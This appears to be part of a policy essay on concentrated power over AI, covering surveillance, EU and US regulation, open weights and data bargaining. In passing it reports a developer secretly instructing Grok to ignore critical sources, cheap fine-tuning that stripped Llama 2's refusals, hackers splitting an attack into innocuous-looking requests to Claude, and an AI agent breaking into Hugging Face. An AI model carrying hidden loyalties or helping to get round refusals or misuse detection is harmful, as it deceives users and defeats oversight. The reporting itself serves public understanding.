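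The ACLU and CDT point out that the executive often decides in secret what the law allows, so a supplier may have reason to refuse a use even if the government calls it lawful. After 2001, government lawyers approved warrantless wiretapping in opinions that the public did not see for years. People who can't prove that the state watched them can rarely sue. A supplier may be one of the few outsiders who know what an agency wants to do. If AI replaces the analysts and soldiers who might have refused an order, a supplier's refusal could preserve some of the protection they provided.

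The power to refuse is also weaker than the power to give orders. Anthropic couldn't stop the Pentagon from watching anyone, and Amodei offered to help it move to another supplier. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians have supported the company's request for a rehearing, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026). Employees of OpenAI and Google had backed the company in March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

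The effect of a developer's refusal depends largely on whether the government can go elsewhere. European ministers could reach most phones only through Apple and Google, whereas the Pentagon had a deal with OpenAI within hours. Anthropic's refusal therefore took very little away from an elected government, but by itself it also did little to prevent surveillance. If one developer pulled far ahead of the rest, its refusal could stop a government from abusing AI or from doing something voters wanted, and the same few executives would make the decision in both cases.

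Legislators could decide the surveillance question instead of leaving it to executives. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to get, but the Senate never passed it. The Pentagon's supporters can say that Congress considered the practice and left it legal. Anthropic's supporters can answer that the House voted to ban it, and that the Senate's inaction is a poor reason to make a company help.

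## Where the proposed remedies agree and where they conflict

A law against buying location records would restrain government agencies but would not reduce the power of AI developers. Critics of the data economy and AI safety researchers have each proposed ways to limit that power. They agree on more than you would expect from their theories, especially about what outsiders should be able to see.

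### Letting outsiders see what developers do

The Grok case shows why no single kind of scrutiny is enough. A rule requiring xAI to publish Grok's system prompt from the start would have let anyone read the instruction to ignore sources that criticised Musk and Trump. Publishing the prompt wouldn't reveal a slant that a developer introduced in training. An auditor could find such a slant by asking successive versions of the model the same political questions, but perhaps only an employee could say whether it was deliberate.

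Forethought wants developers to disclose what their models can do, how the models should behave and how the company uses its compute. It also wants auditors to search models, training data and code for hidden loyalties. 80,000 Hours proposes stronger whistleblower protections as well. Zuboff could support all of this, since secrecy is a large part of what she calls epistemic inequality.

European law already contains much of it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as harmful manipulation and loss of control. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The European Commission's AI Office can now demand documents,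 test models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's mid-2026 rate of revenue, 3 percent would be about $1.4 billion. The office can also order a model off the market and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

ChatGPT has further duties because the Commission classified it as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act on August 31. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* lists independent annual audits, assessments of risks to elections and mental health, and data access for approved researchers, all due by January 2027. The data access could allow some of the missing research on how chatbots affect political opinion. But according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI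 and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It isn't yet clear how far the duties extend to answers that ChatGPT writes without searching.

These rules depend on companies reporting incidents and officials acting on the reports. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A leading member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned about it from a company's blog post. The EU also has a voluntary code on how to comply with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. Meta did not, and Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

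Both traditions also want to limit how governments use AI. Forethought proposes that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup. The EU has done less to limit government use. Its AI Act exempts military and national security uses, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for AI in policing, hiring and credit from August 2026 to December 2027.

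80,000 Hours warns that stronger public oversight could make a power grab harder for companies but easier for officials. Forethought admits that a leader who was seizing power could remove many of the safeguards it recommends, and it has more confidence in those that no one person can remove.

### Models that nobody can recall

In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish spent less than $200 retraining Meta's Llama 2 so that it almost never refused a harmful request. Meta had trained the model to refuse, but anyone with the weights can change them, and Meta couldn't recall the copies people had downloaded. A developer that keeps its weights private can close an abuser's account or correct the model for everyone.

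This matters most for rare but enormous harms. If a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, one malicious user in a million might be too many, and the release would be permanent.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that critics of open weights should ask how much more a person could do with an open model than with a search engine or a closed model. They found that researchers had rarely measured this. Their argument works well for propaganda and fraudulent emails, which closed models can also write. It gets weaker as models learn to do things that no website explains. But a ban on open weights in one country would achieve little while developers elsewhere publish models only months behind the leaders.

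People who worry about developers' power can see an advantage in downloaded models that can't be recalled, because a developer can't add a secret instruction overnight to a model that a newspaper runs on its own server. But the developer also couldn't refuse a government that wanted to use a downloaded model for mass surveillance, so a stand like Anthropic's against the Pentagon would be pointless.

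Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, doubt that openness spreads power very far. They argue that it does little if closed models stay ahead of open ones, or if people need capital to profit from the open ones. A small firm may be able to afford to run ten copies of a free model, while a cloud company can run a million.

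80,000 Hours suggests a compromise in which developers share their best models widely if that is safe, and only with several trusted groups, such as legislators and auditors, if it isn't. A developer shouldn't decide alone whether wide sharing is safe, because it has a commercial reason to judge its most valuable model too dangerous to share.

### More developers or a single project

Splitting up a leading AI developer can reduce its power over prices and rules but give the resulting companies a reason to skip tests. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its rivals and needs two months to test a new model. It can run the tests and still release the model four months before anyone else. If a court splits the company into two equal halves with the same technology, either half could lose its customers to the other by waiting two months.

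80,000 Hours accepts that a sole developer would not face this pressure and might therefore be less likely to lose control of its AI. A single project under government supervision could also keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists and stop work when a test went badly. These are the best arguments for centralisation, and 80,000 Hours makes them even though it considers concentrated power one of the world's most pressing problems.

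The best argument against a single national project is that nobody could check it. Rival developers can test each other's claims, hire each other's dissatisfied staff and offer governments and customers an alternative. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling to everyone else. Under a single national project, a company could not refuse such terms, and customers would have no other developer to turn to. Forethought therefore advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks.

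Competition and safety are easier to combine when the same rule binds every competitor. Boeing and Airbus compete, but neither can sell an airliner before regulators certify it, so neither gains by skipping the tests. AI developers would struggle to set such a rule themselves, because an agreement between rivals to delay their products looks like a cartel. A legislature can impose the delay, but only on companies in its jurisdiction, so a common rule for American and Chinese developers would require an agreement between their governments.

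Regulators can also promote competition among compute suppliers without splitting up any developer. The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes extra duties on large "gatekeepers". Amazon and Microsoft, which together have about 55 percent of the European cloud market, may soon be designated gatekeepers for cloud services too, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. They would then have six months to make their services work with rivals' and to stop locking in customers or favouring their own products, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny*. The Commission had not announced a decision by early December 2026. Amazon says European customers already have plenty of choice, and Microsoft has pointed to Google's significant share of the market.

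A designation would address one of the risks Anthropic describes to its investors, that its suppliers could favour their own models. It wouldn't reduce the cost of compute, which keeps newcomers out more than any contract term does. A designation would also provoke the US government. The Digital Markets Act has led to fines of €500 million for Apple, €200 million for Meta and €890 million for Google. After the Google fine, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

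### Reading conversations to catch misuse

In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, using Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The hackers divided the work into small requests and claimed to be doing legitimate security tests. Such an attack may be visible only to someone who looks at many requests together, so a developer that deleted every conversation immediately would be much less likely to detect it.

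But anything a developer stores can serve other purposes later. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in the New York Times' copyright lawsuit. The order covered millions of people who had nothing to do with the case, and OpenAI had to keep saving new chats until September. Police can also demand records with a warrant, and a developer under financial pressure can start using them for advertising.

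A law can reduce this conflict by restricting what companies may use data for. Software can scan conversations and pass only suspicious ones to a small team, while the company deletes the rest after a few weeks. The law can then forbid the company from training models on the safety records it keeps or using them for advertising, which would stop them from becoming what Zuboff calls behavioural surplus. Such a law wouldn't settle what counts as misuse. A system that looks for people planning cyberattacks could also look for people planning a strike, so somebody outside the company has to check what the system looks for.

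US states have created a similar conflict by accident. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), complains that some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already distinguishes between purposes for using personal data. It lets a company process the data without consent if the company has a "legitimate interest", such as preventing fraud, that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. AI developers often rely on this provision to train their models, but whether it covers training is disputed.

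On October 21, 2026, the EU's member states agreed to support a new Article 88bis, which would let companies rely on legitimate interest when they develop or operate AI. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that this is only the governments' negotiating position. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and the text could still change completely.

Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer who has won major privacy cases, calls the proposal a "digital expropriation". His group noyb says it presumes that a company's interest in AI outweighs the individual's interests. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports noyb's objection that the proposed article would justify data processing on the basis of the technology a company uses, whatever the purpose. Personalised advertising that now requires consent might become lawful without it if AI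 carried it out. The proposal would also cover old posts by people who have never used a chatbot. People could object to the use of their data, but they already have that right.

The governments want clearer rules that make it easier for European companies to compete. Critics answer that few European companies have the data or capital to benefit, so American developers would gain most. If the critics are right, the EU would be making data free to take, as Cohen describes legislators doing, with little benefit to its own companies.

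Accounts of the agreement differ on whether it narrows the definition of personal data. The Paypers reports that it does, but White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, writes that the governments rejected the narrower definition the Commission had proposed. The disagreement seems to come from a new Article 25a. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the definition stays, but the article sets out when data with the names removed still counts as personal. A list of user codes could be personal data for the company that knows who the users are, but not for another company that has no realistic way of finding out. That is reasonable if the second company really can't identify anyone, but as the example of the nurse's phone showed, a few places and times are often enough to identify a person.

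### Do safety rules protect the largest companies?

In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Many people suspected he wanted to keep competitors out. If complying with a safety law costs $5 million a year, that is about 0.01 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its mid-2026 rate, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. A licensing agency would also depend on the leading developers for expertise, and could come to treat their practices as the standard.

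Legislators have tried to avoid this by exempting small companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report safety concerns. Anthropic supported the law. New York has passed a similar one.

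The threshold of 10²⁶ calculations exempts any ordinary start-up. An H100 chip working at 40 percent of full speed would need about 70 million hours to do that many, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. But a threshold based on compute can miss a capable model that someone trained cheaply, as DeepSeek did.

Some of the largest AI companies welcome safety laws, but the industry's main lobbying effort has opposed them, which suggests that these laws don't mainly protect large companies. CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. CCIA wants one national rule to replace state laws and estimates that this would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is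 extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, based on CCIA's own assumptions.

CCIA reasonably argues that fifty different state laws are hardest on small companies, which can't afford the lawyers to deal with them all. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. But capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, can produce too little regulation as easily as too much. A weak national law that overrode stronger state ones would benefit the leading developers more than a licence requirement would.

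Donald Trump has pushed for such a national standard. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia sponsored a bill that proposed safety plans, incident reports and a right for whistleblowers to sue. The White House called the bill "unfixable" in February 2026, and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one after xAI and the Justice Department sued. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president can't cancel state laws by himself.

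Congress has not yet passed a general law on advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, uses the same threshold as California's law. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Lori Trahan, its Democratic sponsor, is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive. She also wants developers to disclose when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, and to have that work audited. She may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill's prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. They take control in January, though Trump can still veto what they pass.

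Most of these American measures require developers to disclose information, not to get permission. Licensing would restrain developers more, but the licensing agency could abuse its power over them. In February 2026 the Pentagon could threaten Anthropic with the loss of military business. If the administration had also been able to revoke the company's licence, it could have threatened to shut the company down.

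Even a well-designed safety rule may not reduce a developer's power. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that product-safety rules examine particular uses after a company has built the system, and that individual rights deal with one person's complaint at a time. Neither addresses whether a single company controls too much, so a model could pass every test even if its developer were the only company anyone could buy from.

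### Would the data remedies reach a subscription business?

A useful test of the remedies proposed by critics of the data economy is how they would apply to a developer that sells subscriptions, carries no advertising and trains mostly on synthetic data and on tasks that software can grade. Anthropic comes closest, although it also trains on public text and many users' chats.

Zuboff's proposed ban on secret data extraction would hardly affect an AI developer that charges for its service and openly says which conversations it keeps. Such a company could go on growing until it dominated the market. The ban would greatly affect Meta, and would stop OpenAI from secretly collecting records of what people buy elsewhere.

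Viljoen's remedy would have more effect if the developer needed data that a public institution controlled. A national health service, for example, could lend patients' records for medical research and let a board that included patients set the conditions, such as a ban on any use by insurers. The board would have bargaining power because the developer couldn't get the same records elsewhere. That power wouldn't extend to a developer training a model on mathematics problems with known answers, because that training doesn't require the records.

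Viljoen's basic idea, that the people affected should share in decisions, could apply to models as well as data. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. Such a process could work however a developer gets its data or its money. But Anthropic chose to run the experiment and could ignore the outcome, whereas Viljoen wants institutions whose decisions are binding.

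Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposes treating companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of a doctor or lawyer. They would have to keep what they learn confidential, handle it carefully and not use it against the person it came from. Because these duties follow from a user's trust and don't depend on how the company makes money, they would apply to subscription businesses. An AI agent with a duty of loyalty couldn't book a more expensive hotel room just because the hotel paid a larger commission.

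In 2019 Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen objected that directors of most large American companies already owe loyalty to shareholders. Facebook profits from getting users to reveal more than they need to, while a doctor doesn't usually profit from getting patients to do so. Khan and Pozen thought Facebook couldn't be loyal to users without giving up its business model, and that talk of loyalty would distract legislators from breaking up dominant firms. Balkin answered that a statute would take priority over shareholders' interests, as other laws do.

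Khan and Pozen's objection is much weaker for a company that users pay. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose against profit. A more important problem for such a company is that when an employer buys the service, a developer loyal to that employer might have to show it what its staff typed. Loyalty to the customer also doesn't help the translator whose work the model replaces, or Ben in Viljoen's tattoo example. Professional duties still suggest a way to handle misuse. American lawyers must keep clients' secrets, but most states let them disclose a secret to prevent a death.

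Vincent and colleagues propose that people who produce information bargain over it collectively. They start from an old problem in economics. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero, even when producing it was expensive. Copyright and the difficulty of extracting useful knowledge from a mass of documents have helped keep prices up, but AI removes much of that difficulty. The profits then go to whoever has the capital to exploit information that everyone can see, and in the extreme case a few enormous holders of capital own nearly everything.

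Bargaining together could raise what people are paid for their data. Suppose 1,000 legal translators each have an unpublished archive of their work. Access to all the archives would earn a developer an extra $10 million a year, but the archives overlap so much that each adds only $100 a year once the developer has the rest. If the developer negotiates with each translator separately, and each expects the others to sell, it can pay them $100,000 a year in total. If the translators refuse to sell except as a group, they can ask for up to $10 million a year.

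Vincent and colleagues present this as a safety measure because a group could demand more than money. It could forbid certain uses, require reports on how the developer uses the data, or withhold some material so that auditors could test a model on questions that were not in its training data. They doubt that regulation alone would be enough, since AI companies have political influence and laws apply only within borders. But their plan also depends on governments declaring such groups legal, because competition law may treat sellers who set terms together as a cartel. They also admit that a labour cartel could harm markets.

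The subscription developer can get around a data union by buying data from people outside it, using public text or generating synthetic data. If US courts keep allowing developers to train on books they have bought, a group of authors can't charge much more than the price of a copy. The doctors and programmers who write and check the tasks that models train on may have the most bargaining power. The developer already has to pay them as workers, so an ordinary trade union might do more for them than a new kind of data institution.

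Successful bargaining could also help the richest developers, because a company that can pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case can afford licences that a newcomer can't. Vincent and colleagues suggest that producers could let everyone except the market leaders use a shared pool of data for free. That would help smaller developers catch up, which would weaken the leaders but could also give them less time to test their models.
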